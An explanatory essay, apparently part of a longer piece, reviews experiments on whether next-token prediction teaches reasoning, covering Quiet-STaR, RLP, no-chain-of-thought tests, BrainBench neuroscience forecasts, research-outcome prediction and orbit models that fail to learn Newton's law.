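Models trained to predict text learn from the bad examples too. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained the base model Mistral 7B on mathematical web pages and asked it how much Janet earns from the eggs her ducks lay. One answer was written as the transcript of a lesson. The pupil correctly works out that nine eggs are left, then subtracts one for no reason, and the conversation moves on to someone's weight loss.

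Even good records are selective, since a published proof leaves out the approaches that failed. Newman's argument still holds in that weaker form. One remedy Newman discusses is to train on the work itself. Google researchers trained a model on the sequence of edits that programmers make. Starting from a blank file, it wrote a working skeleton and then added functions to it. Newman doubted that language models could reason through a complex task in words without some such further training. Developers have since built models that can, but they used a great deal of reinforcement learning.

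### Thinking after every token

If text often depends on steps that writers leave out, a model should predict it better after writing those steps out. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor would gain nothing, because the text so far already determines any steps it could write. But a network with a fixed number of layers might gain a lot.

In their method, the model pauses after every token of a web page and writes several short *thoughts*. It then predicts the next few real tokens with each thought in view. A small extra network decides how far to trust that prediction over the one the model would have made without thinking. This is necessary because untrained thoughts make predictions worse. The reward for a thought $c$ is

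$$r(c)=\log p(x_{\text{next}}\mid x_{\text{past}},c)-\log\bar p(x_{\text{next}}\mid x_{\text{past}})$$

where $\bar p$ is the average over all the thoughts at that point. Training makes the better-than-average thoughts more probable. Nobody tells the model what a good thought looks like.

Averaged over all tokens, predictions hardly improved. Zelikman and colleagues had expected this, conjecturing that extra thought makes little or no difference for most stretches of most online text. For example, the next letters after "the person is run-" are almost certainly "ing", so thinking about them won't improve the prediction.

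The improvement was concentrated in tokens that are hard to predict. For many of these, it helps to recall something relevant, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. On a page about magnesium nitride that broke off after "can be", the model's thought was the equation for making the compound from magnesium and nitrogen. That made the real continuation, about heating the metal, easier to predict. Another useful thought was a rough draft of the words that came next.

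So thinking helped with some hard tokens, but often because the model recalled a fact, which draws on breadth of expertise at least as much as on depth of reasoning.

Scores on reasoning tests rose more clearly. Without training on either test, the model went from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on a test of common sense. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Training on general web pages instead of mathematical ones also helped, but less (8.1% and 42.6%). These experiments used a fairly small model and very short thoughts, so they don't set a limit on how much thinking could improve prediction. A follow-up, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), starts training with thoughts and then returns in stages to ordinary next-token prediction, so that the finished model doesn't need to write them.

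### Longer reasoning about a single token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, let a 14-billion-parameter model reason at length before making one guess about what came next in a text. The reward was 1 if the guess matched the text and 0 if it didn't. The training text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and a smaller model identified the tokens hard to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses on solutions the model had not trained on.

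| How the model predicts | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At once | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| After reasoning, before this training | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After reasoning, after this training | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Reasoning adds three or four percentage points to each column, about as much as using a model with more than twice as many parameters. Even the "easy" column leaves out the tokens the model predicted most confidently, so the gain across whole solutions would be smaller. Guessing more tokens correctly also doesn't guarantee a lower loss, because a model that settles on one answer after reasoning may give too little probability to the others.

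The middle row is odd because this model had already learned to solve problems fairly well by written reasoning. Some of the failures may be trivial, such as not giving an answer in the expected form. But reasoning well about what somebody will write next does seem to be a different skill from reasoning well about a problem.

An example of the trained model's thoughts suggests why. The text explains how to calculate the magnitude of a vector and breaks off after "we can go over some". The thoughts describe what teaching materials usually do after explaining a formula, then list common continuations, including "examples", "steps" and "methods". This requires familiarity with many textbooks rather than any reasoning about vectors.

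Still, the practice made the model slightly better at answering questions. Its score with reasoning rose from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA and from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, both broad multiple-choice tests.

### A reward measured in bits

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, objected that a model which already reasons well can't show whether the method helps a base model. They also replaced the all-or-nothing reward. Theirs compares the probability that the model gives to the real next token after a thought $c$ with the probability from a copy of the model that doesn't think:

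$$r(c)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{\text{next}}\mid x_{\text{past}},c)}{p_\phi(x_{\text{next}}\mid x_{\text{past}})}$$

The copy's weights $\phi$ follow the model's weights $\theta$ with a delay, so the model can't get rewarded for long just for moving away from an outdated copy. With base-2 logarithms, a thought that doubles the probability of the right token gets a reward of 1. The average reward over a text is the number of bits per token by which thinking lowers the loss relative to the copy, which makes it a natural measure of how much reasoning helps to predict that text.

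This training takes a lot of compute because the model writes 16 thoughts, each up to 2,048 tokens long, to learn from one token of text. That can total more than 30,000 tokens of thinking, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues used only one randomly chosen token from each document.

In their main results, training a base model with 1.7 billion parameters to reason before predicting raised its score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After both versions had gone through the same later training, the reasoning version scored 42.5% and the ordinary version 39.9%. In another comparison, the ordinary version was trained on 35 times as much text, to use the same amount of computation, and still scored lower, at 38.0% against 43.4%.

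The gains didn't depend on mathematical text. In a third comparison, training on academic papers took the average from 34.2% to 41.7%, and training on material from the web took it to 42.1%. (The web material consisted of questions and answers, so it wasn't quite ordinary prose.)

A 12-billion-parameter model improved far more, from 42.8% to 61.3%, but much of the gain probably didn't come from new reasoning ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 54% to 79% after training on 250 million tokens, a tiny addition to the almost 20 trillion it had already been trained on. It can't have learned that many facts from so little extra text, so it more likely learned to use information it had already learned. On one set of competition problems, its score fell from 71% to 57%. After later training, its lead over the ordinary version shrank to 2.8 points (68.1% against 65.3%),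 and the ordinary version was ahead on one way of averaging the science tests.

The advantage of about three points is modest, but it persists after later training. This suggests that reasoning improves prediction often enough for a model to learn some reasoning by predicting text, even if it helps little with the average token.

### Notes written after the fact

Later work has looked for versions that use less compute. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the whole next segment of a text rather than one token. *REER-PT* (2026) prepares the reasoning in advance. It looks for passages that are hard to predict but can be inferred from what came before, searches for reasoning notes that make the real continuation easier to predict, and inserts the notes into the training text. The notes lowered perplexity by 0.42 to 7.29, depending on the comparison.

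A fall of 7.29 in perplexity is worth about 1.9 bits per token if perplexity started at 10, but only about 0.3 bits if it started at 40. The search also chooses notes by checking them against the continuation, which someone predicting the text can't do. By the mixture bound, choosing the best of 16 notes afterwards can make a passage look up to 4 bits easier than it is for a predictor that has to weigh all 16 equally. Very few of the notes' longer phrases occur word for word in the source, so the notes aren't simply copies of the answer, but a note can still reveal the answer in other words.

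None of these experiments found that reasoning makes ordinary prose much more predictable. *Quiet-STaR* came closest to testing this directly and found little gain on average. The later experiments selected difficult tokens, used mathematical text, or mainly measured something other than loss. A large 2026 model given plenty of time to reason might do better on news stories or history books.

### What models can do without writing anything

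The benefit of written steps also depends on how much a model can do without them, an ability that has grown quickly. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems that they had to answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, including one about the number of ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, solved 37%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 20% and the small Claude Haiku 3 10%.

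Greenblatt avoided better-known problem collections because Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on them regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorised the answers.

A second test used generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99. The table shows the percentage the model answered correctly when the prompt included each problem once and when it repeated the problem ten times.

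| Model | Problem given once | Problem given ten times |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 |

Repeating the problem greatly improved the newer models' scores but didn't help the older models. Meaningless filler had a similar effect. When the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the question, Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems rose from 45% to 51%, and dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well. The extra tokens probably let the network work on several parts of a problem in parallel, though they don't lengthen the chain of steps. Repeating the problem probably also lets the network process the beginning of the second copy with the question already in context. Greenblatt cautions that the benefit might be limited to arithmetic.

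Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* reports that Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that would take a good high-school contestant 3.5 minutes, and that this length had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Reaching four hours, the length of the chemist's afternoon, would take about six more doublings, or about four and a half years if the trend holds.

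Factual questions test dependent steps more cleanly. One two-step question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). A three-step question asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death.

GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones. Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Opus 4 beat the newer Opus 4.5. The figures for Gemini could be too high, because Google doesn't let users switch its reasoning off and Greenblatt had to use a workaround. But progress has continued, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-step questions without written reasoning.

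These scores are well above those Balesni and colleagues found when they taught models pairs of invented facts. Models seem to combine facts much more easily when the facts appeared many times in their original training.

Recalling facts from memory appears to be the main obstacle. When Greenblatt put the relevant facts into the prompt as tables and repeated them, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two or three steps perfectly and chains of four steps more than 75% of the time. Evidently, a model can do four lookups in a row in one pass if the facts are in the prompt, but recalling each fact from memory uses additional layers. Models were also better at adding up several recalled numbers, which they can look up in parallel, than at following a chain of the same length.

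These are finished products, so training after text prediction may account for some of the improvement. Whatever its source, the improvement means a large model can probably fill in two or three short steps that an author skipped. But if the author skipped an afternoon's work, the model will predict the result poorly unless it has already learned the answer in training.

### Reasoning like a person or for the sake of predicting one

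Christiano asked whether a model does its best thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by making that prediction. The experiments now give a partial answer.

The best evidence comes from a base model, because nobody has rewarded it for solving problems. In Zelikman and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B got 5.9% on GSM8K when it had to answer at once. An ordinarily trained version scored 40.6% on a sample of 128 problems when it continued from "Let's think step by step" and the researchers took the most common of eight answers. Voting accounts for some of the difference, but surely not most of it. Text predictors of that generation were far better at school mathematics when they imitated someone working through a problem.

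Opus 4.5 has the same gap at a higher level. It solved 45% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it answered immediately and about 91% when it reasoned in writing first. This comparison is less clean because reinforcement learning had probably changed how the model reasons in writing.

Without special training, models predict the next word of a text much better by answering at once than by reasoning first. Dong and colleagues' model was right about 42% of the time on the easy set without reasoning and 3% with the reasoning it had learned for solving problems. Reasoning helped only after the model was trained specially for this task. That fits Christiano's guess that each way of thinking would be smarter in some respects. Models know a great deal about how texts continue that nobody has written down as a series of steps.

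The distinction affects how a model could come to reason more deeply than the people who wrote its training text. If it reasons by predicting a person who thinks aloud, its steps are ones that people write down, and Christiano notes that they lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons that people's steps do. Such a model can still go further than any of those writers by taking more steps or by combining steps from several fields. But it will rarely take a kind of step that nobody writes down, and it may copy both the arithmetic and the confusion in the lesson about Janet's ducks.

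Computation inside the network isn't tied to human habits in this way, because training changes it in whatever way lowers the loss. People don't count to 300 before answering a question, so models can't have learned from human examples how to use the extra computation that such filler allows.

Thoughts that a model learns to write to improve its predictions fall somewhere in between. They start as imitations of human writing, and training then rewards those that make the next tokens more probable, whether or not a person would have written them. Zelikman and colleagues expected such thoughts to stay at least partly readable because the network has learned to model language, but they added nothing to the training to keep them readable. They also warn that a readable thought may not accurately describe what the network computed.

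## Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the results section of a paper. It records what the authors observed, so their intelligence sets no limit on how hard it is to predict. But scientists try to predict results when they choose which experiments to run, so their predictions can be compared with those of models.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, made this comparison with a test called BrainBench.

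### Real and altered abstracts

The test uses abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists rewrote each one to report a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. They left the background and methods unchanged and edited the rest as needed to keep the abstract coherent. This produced 200 pairs, and GPT-4 produced another 100 under similar instructions. The task is to pick the real abstract from each pair, so guessing scores 50% on average.

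The models didn't answer in words. The researchers measured the perplexity of each version and took the lower one as the model's choice. The two versions are identical up to the first changed token, $k$, so nothing before that affects the choice. If both have $T$ tokens, the model is right when

$$\sum_{t=k}^{T}\log_2\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p(x'_t\mid x'_{<t})}>0$$

where $x$ is the real abstract, $x'$ is the altered one and $x_{<t}$ means the tokens before $t$. This makes BrainBench a test of next-token prediction itself, with no written reasoning.

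The researchers recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter, and kept 171 after checks for attention and cheating. They had ten years of research experience on average. Each judged nine pairs, and the analysis left out any paper that the person recognised.

The experts were right 63.4% of the time. Those in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on a question did only slightly better, at 66.2%. Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the experts. These were open models from 2022 and 2023, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, far weaker than the models of 2026. Base models did better than versions tuned for conversation, so that tuning doesn't explain the models' success.

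The experts worked from memory because using outside resources counted as cheating. A neuroscientist with access to a library and a week to use it might do much better.

Even a lead this large reduces loss very little. Suppose a 300-token abstract reports one finding that could equally have gone either way. A predictor that assigns 81% probability to one direction, and is right that often, has a loss about 0.30 bits lower than one that assigns 50% to each. At 63%, the loss is about 0.05 bits lower. Averaged over the abstract, the difference between the 81% and 63% predictors is less than 0.001 bits per token.

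### Had the models already read the papers?

Luo and colleagues first checked for memorisation by comparing each text's perplexity with how well zlib, an ordinary file compressor, could compress it. If a model easily predicts a text that compresses badly, the text was probably in its training data. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but BrainBench didn't.

This check is weaker than it sounds. For some models, the researchers knew which papers were in the training data, and those papers gave much the same ratios as papers that weren't. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store a paper they were trained on once as a general pattern and not word for word. They may be right, but then the check would probably miss a BrainBench paper that a model was trained on once.

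The dates are more convincing evidence that the models had not seen the test papers. According to the preprint of *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Galactica's training data ended in July 2022, Llama 2's in September and Falcon's in December, all before the journal published the papers. Preprints of some papers could have appeared before those dates. If they had helped, the models should have done better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, but the researchers found no such trend.

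The cleanest control is a model whose training text the researchers chose. For *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo, Sun and Love trained GPT-2 networks only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, about 1.3 billion tokens. The smallest network (124 million parameters) got 63% of the pairs right, and the largest (774 million) got 72%. The training text contained no preprints or BrainBench abstracts, so a model can beat these experts without having seen the answers.

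| Who or what chose | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, neuroscience only | 63% |
| Experts | 63.4% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters, general text | 70.5% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, neuroscience only | 72% |
| Average of the fifteen main models | 81.4% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters, general text | 82.5% |

(Microsoft released Phi-3 in April 2024, so it may have seen some of the test papers.)

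The researchers also trained Mistral 7B further on the same 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience text. This raised its accuracy by three points, to 86%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

### Pooled regularities or reasoning from mechanisms

A model could reach these scores in two main ways. It might combine weak regularities from thousands of papers, such as which brain regions usually go with which tasks. Or it might reason from mechanism to outcome, working out what a drug does to a receptor and how that should affect the animal's behaviour.

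When Luo and colleagues removed the background and methods and showed the models only the sentences with altered results, accuracy fell sharply. Substituting sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield recovered only part of the loss, so the models use the details of the study. But this fits either broad expertise or deep reasoning, because someone who has read reports of fifty similar experiments can connect a method with its usual result without working out why it happens.

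The background in an abstract may also hint at the result, because authors write it after they know the result and tend to choose it to lead up to that result. The perplexity comparison also covers everything after the first change, including the conclusion. The preprint describes cases in which a model's perplexity favored the altered abstract at the first changed word but the real one by the end. Part of the 81% may therefore come from detecting which abstract is more internally consistent. The comparison with the experts is still fair because they read the same abstracts, but the score probably overstates how well the models could predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

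Models may also have relied on wording to choose between abstracts. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) reports that rephrasing an abstract's idea usually changes its perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. The two versions in a BrainBench pair may differ by even less, so this is only slightly reassuring. The models' poor scores on isolated sentences are better evidence that wording alone wasn't enough to choose correctly.

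The small models' scores are evidence for pooling. Luo, Sun and Love tested whether patterns in the literature could explain the scores without any general reasoning ability, and a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 matched the experts. GPT-2 reasons poorly, and a version this small is very unlikely to have derived results from the biology. It did need its own tokenizer, which kept more technical terms whole. Training from scratch with GPT-2's usual tokenizer worked less well.

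That leaves the gap between 63% and 81%, which could come from better reasoning or from more knowledge. Among the fifteen main models, those with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, up to 180 billion. This doesn't settle the question, because one would expect the largest models to do better whether the gap came from long chains of reasoning or from knowledge. The test's 200 pairs are also too few to reveal a difference of two or three points.

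An experiment with reversed text supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 on the same papers with every character in reverse order. These models had higher perplexity than the ordinary ones but did just as well on BrainBench. They read the conclusion before the methods, so they can't be working forwards from the set-up to the result. They could in principle infer the methods from the results, but the simpler explanation is that both kinds of model learn which methods and results go together.

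Luo and colleagues suspected that results in neuroscience depend on many noisy, interacting signals and that step-by-step reasoning would not help to predict them, but they did not test this.

### What people add

Different models tended to have difficulty with the same pairs. The correlation in difficulty averaged 0.75 between two models, but was only 0.15 between a model and the experts. So although the experts did worse overall, they were sometimes right where the models were wrong.

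In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined people's answers with those of three Llama 2 chat models, giving more weight to confident answers. Adding a person improved every team of models, even though each model alone outperformed the people. A person and a model also did better together than two models did. When the researchers ignored confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

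This shows that people have useful information that the models lack or fail to use. It might be an understanding of mechanisms, or just as well laboratory experience that nobody writes down. Yáñez and colleagues used the pairs written by GPT-4, on which the models' lead was smaller. They note that a much stronger model might gain nothing from a human partner.

### Choosing between research ideas

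In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) considered BrainBench too easy and built a test that contains no results to recognise. A model reads descriptions of two methods for the same AI task, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and predicts which did better on several benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after June 2024, the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

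GPT-4.1 was initially right about 52% of the time, even with a tool for finding older papers. Further training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs raised this to 77%. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 64.4% right, while the majority view of five experts was right on 48.9%, no better than chance. The difference is only seven pairs, and counting only the best expert on each topic would raise the experts' score to 60%. The system also got 21 of 33 unpublished comparisons right (63.6%), but someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

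Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than chance, which may be too harsh. Each model was given every pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped, and had to pick the better idea both times. Two independent random guesses would both be right only 25% of the time. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, use the same rule and a 25% baseline.

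A model could also succeed by learning that newer or more complicated methods tend to win. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They then tested 289 other features that a language model suggested might predict the winner. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it didn't. So shortcuts seem to explain some of the success, but not most of it.

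The model's prior knowledge mattered a great deal. Training on the same 6,000 pairs raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, only from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 had both better reasoning and more recent knowledge.

Mule and colleagues got a similar score, 77.1%, from a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, after training it on about 10,600 pairs. GPT-5, without such training, got 61.1%. But their main test isn't really a forecast, because its ideas date from the same years as those in the training set. On pairs from other fields of machine learning, taken from papers from 2024 onwards, the small model fell to 45.7% and GPT-5 to 46.0%.

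### Does it help to reason first?

These studies also tested the kind of reasoning that Luo and colleagues expected to be useless for neuroscience. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before choosing, using explanations it had written that led to correct answers. It scored 48%, compared with 77% when trained only on the outcomes. Wen and colleagues suspect the explanations were poor, because a model that often guesses can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning.

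Mule and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without prescribing the reasoning. The resulting models scored 71% to 73% on their main test, below the 77.1% for answering directly. On a version of Wen and colleagues' test, the best reasoning model did better than the direct one, scoring 67.5% compared with 63.4%.

That is weak evidence for reasoning, given what the model wrote. The version that scored 67.5% often gave empty explanations, for example that one idea was "more recent" when neither description had a date. Another version stopped writing any reasoning partway through training. When the researchers then penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before choosing, and still scored 65.9%. Most of what these models had learned was evidently not in the written steps.

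Newer models do benefit. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, used models to propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then ran the changed programs. They gave five models the code, its current score and the proposed change, and had them predict the new score. Because the researchers ran the experiments themselves, no published paper could contain the results.

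Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the results best. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49, meaning the actual results accounted for about half the variation in them, and it got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised its $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.49. GPT-6 Astra improved from 0.28 to 0.38, but two weaker models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, hardly changed.

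So reasoning can improve forecasts, at least for strong models and when the prompt contains the whole mechanism. A program's code largely determines what it will do, but nobody could write down everything that determines how a rat will behave. Even with programs, Opus 5.5 reached about 70% of its final $R^2$ at the lowest setting. Some of the gain may also come from reinforcement learning.

All five models underestimated large changes. Opus 5.5's $R^2$ ranged from 0.39 on a task about recognising dog breeds to 0.94 on one about classifying abusive comments.

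### Where forecasts fail

The results in the natural sciences are much less impressive. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and what was measured, then asks what happened. Without web access, the models got between 14% and 26% right, while experts in the relevant subfields got about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would score at most about 13%.

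Most of these questions require a number or an explanation, whereas BrainBench requires only a choice between two results, so the low scores don't contradict BrainBench. They do show how much of the earlier success depended on being given the right answer as an option.

Experts were far better than the models at judging when they could predict a result. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment, but about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models' own ratings were almost unrelated to whether they were right. On BrainBench, however, the models' choices were more accurate when the difference in perplexity was larger. The models may have captured some uncertainty there that their stated ratings don't reflect.

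Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background facts selected by experts. This raised accuracy by about three points on average, even though the models already knew over 70% of the facts. Leaving out the facts they knew made most models less accurate. When the models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell. So they often had the knowledge but failed to pick out what mattered, which is a failure of breadth as well as of reasoning.

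*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from another benchmark, called CUSP.

Models have had more success predicting results in social science. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4's predictions of how experiments would change Americans' survey answers correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, and GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters. It did much worse at predicting the results of field experiments and how effects differed between groups such as men and women. Models are trained on text that contains a great many opinions and reactions, so average survey answers are about as close to their training text as an experimental result can be.

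## Looking for unstated laws: planetary orbits and models that read only old texts

Finding the law behind a set of results takes more than guessing the next result from reports of similar experiments, especially if nobody has written the law down. To test whether predictors can find such laws, some researchers train networks on planetary orbits and look inside the networks for Newton's law of gravitation. Others train language models only on old books to see how close the models come to later science.

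### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Early in the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions very well but didn't explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between any two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The same law covers tides and falling apples.

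Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the gravitational force behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and converted them into sequences of positions, 20 billion tokens in all. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

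Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by training it on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A physicist who knows Newton's law needs very few measurements of that force to work out the rest. The researchers trained the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system, then had it predict the others, which it did badly. The examples were sufficient, because a very simple method did well with them when it had the true masses, positions and velocities. For each prediction, that method used only the forces at the two most similar known points.

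For a second test, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran a *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Two of these were $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $F\propto\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$. Three of the five don't include the distance. When they ran the same search on the simple method's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

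Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas probably don't justify that conclusion, because each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. If no short formula fits the predictions, the search may well return a different poorly fitting one for each sample. The formulas show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they are weak evidence that the network has five laws of its own.

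In the second test, the force was proportional to the planet's mass, but the network could predict orbits without tracking that mass, which has almost no effect on the orbit when the sun is so much heavier. One could also object that this made the test unfair. However, the network failed the first test too, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that mass didn't matter. When they trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, the search still returned an incorrect law, $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$.

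### Models that had read Newton

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 points in time, with the sun at the origin, and the strength of the force at ten of those points. The prompt labelled the force only as an "outcome". Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor.

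The problem is fairly easy for anyone who suspects gravity. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.00002908. Its squared distance from the sun is about 728.3, and multiplying that by the outcome gives 0.0212. Under an inverse-square law this product is constant, so at the planet's last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the outcome should be about 0.0000323. The other nine known values are enough to check the guess.

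So a model that can state a law may still fail to identify where it applies. However, the experiment covered only five solar systems, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

### Kepler was enough

The orbit network's failure could mean that it was bad at finding laws, or that its task didn't require Newton's law. There is good reason to believe the second explanation. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, and they left out the planets' pull on one another. A predictor that modeled only motion along ellipses could have predicted this data perfectly, and adding Newton's law would not have lowered its loss.

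Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found networks doing more or less that after removing two obstacles. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so their network had to learn from the data that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. After training, it had recovered the order of the tokens only roughly (an $R^2$ of 0.86). Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain numbers instead. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the positions during training, which prevented this.

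They then used linear probes, as Karvonen did with chess, to see what the networks represented. When a network had access to the last 100 positions, the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it had access to only the last two, the result reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

A little algebra explains why two positions lead to the force. If $\vec r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $\vec a_i$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then for short steps

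$$\vec r_{i+1}\approx 2\vec r_i-\vec r_{i-1}+\vec a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The only other unknown is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that accurately predicts the third position from the first two has to compute something very close to the force, because those two positions are its only input.

This restriction makes the rediscovery less impressive than it sounds. Liu and colleagues call it a simple, general assumption. It is simple, but choosing two positions requires knowing that a planet's future depends only on where it is and how fast it is moving, which was a large part of what Newton's predecessors had to find out. The network also never outputs a law, and Liu and colleagues point out that a probe can find one only if someone already knows what to look for.

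They also found that the networks with longer memories, which had learned ellipses, predicted better than those that had learned forces. Fitting a curve to 100 noisy positions averages out the noise, whereas two noisy positions give a bad estimate of the speed. Training for the lowest error therefore favours Kepler's ellipses here. Newton's law would be worth learning on data where ellipses fail, such as the paths of comets that pass close to Jupiter, but neither group trained on such data.

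Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one further to draw the whole board, it often got the board wrong but still got the legal moves right, which are enough for next-token prediction. This partial knowledge still helped when transformers were trained to tell whether black or white had more tiles. The one that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that hadn't.

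The orbit experiments show that a model can predict extremely accurately without learning the deeper law when a shallower one predicts just as well. They don't show that text predictors can't learn deeper laws, because human text contains more than a list of orbital positions. It includes tide tables, artillery manuals and accounts of comets, and knowing one law of force lowers a model's loss a little on all of them.

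### Why the books have to be old

A predictor trained on modern text can learn Newton's law, and nearly every other law one might want it to discover, by reading it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates this. A 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model had to identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the facts, as Einstein's relativity did with the equations of Lorentz's aether theory. The test used three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the quantities had their usual names and in 48%, about chance, when the names were meaningless.

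Relativity was the exception, at 100% either way. The expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognizable whatever the symbols are called, so disguising the problem isn't enough, and the test needs a model that has never read the answer.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed such a test, which would check whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 can discover general relativity. Einstein completed this theory in 1915. It describes gravity as a curvature of space and time, and replaced Newton's account of gravity as a force.

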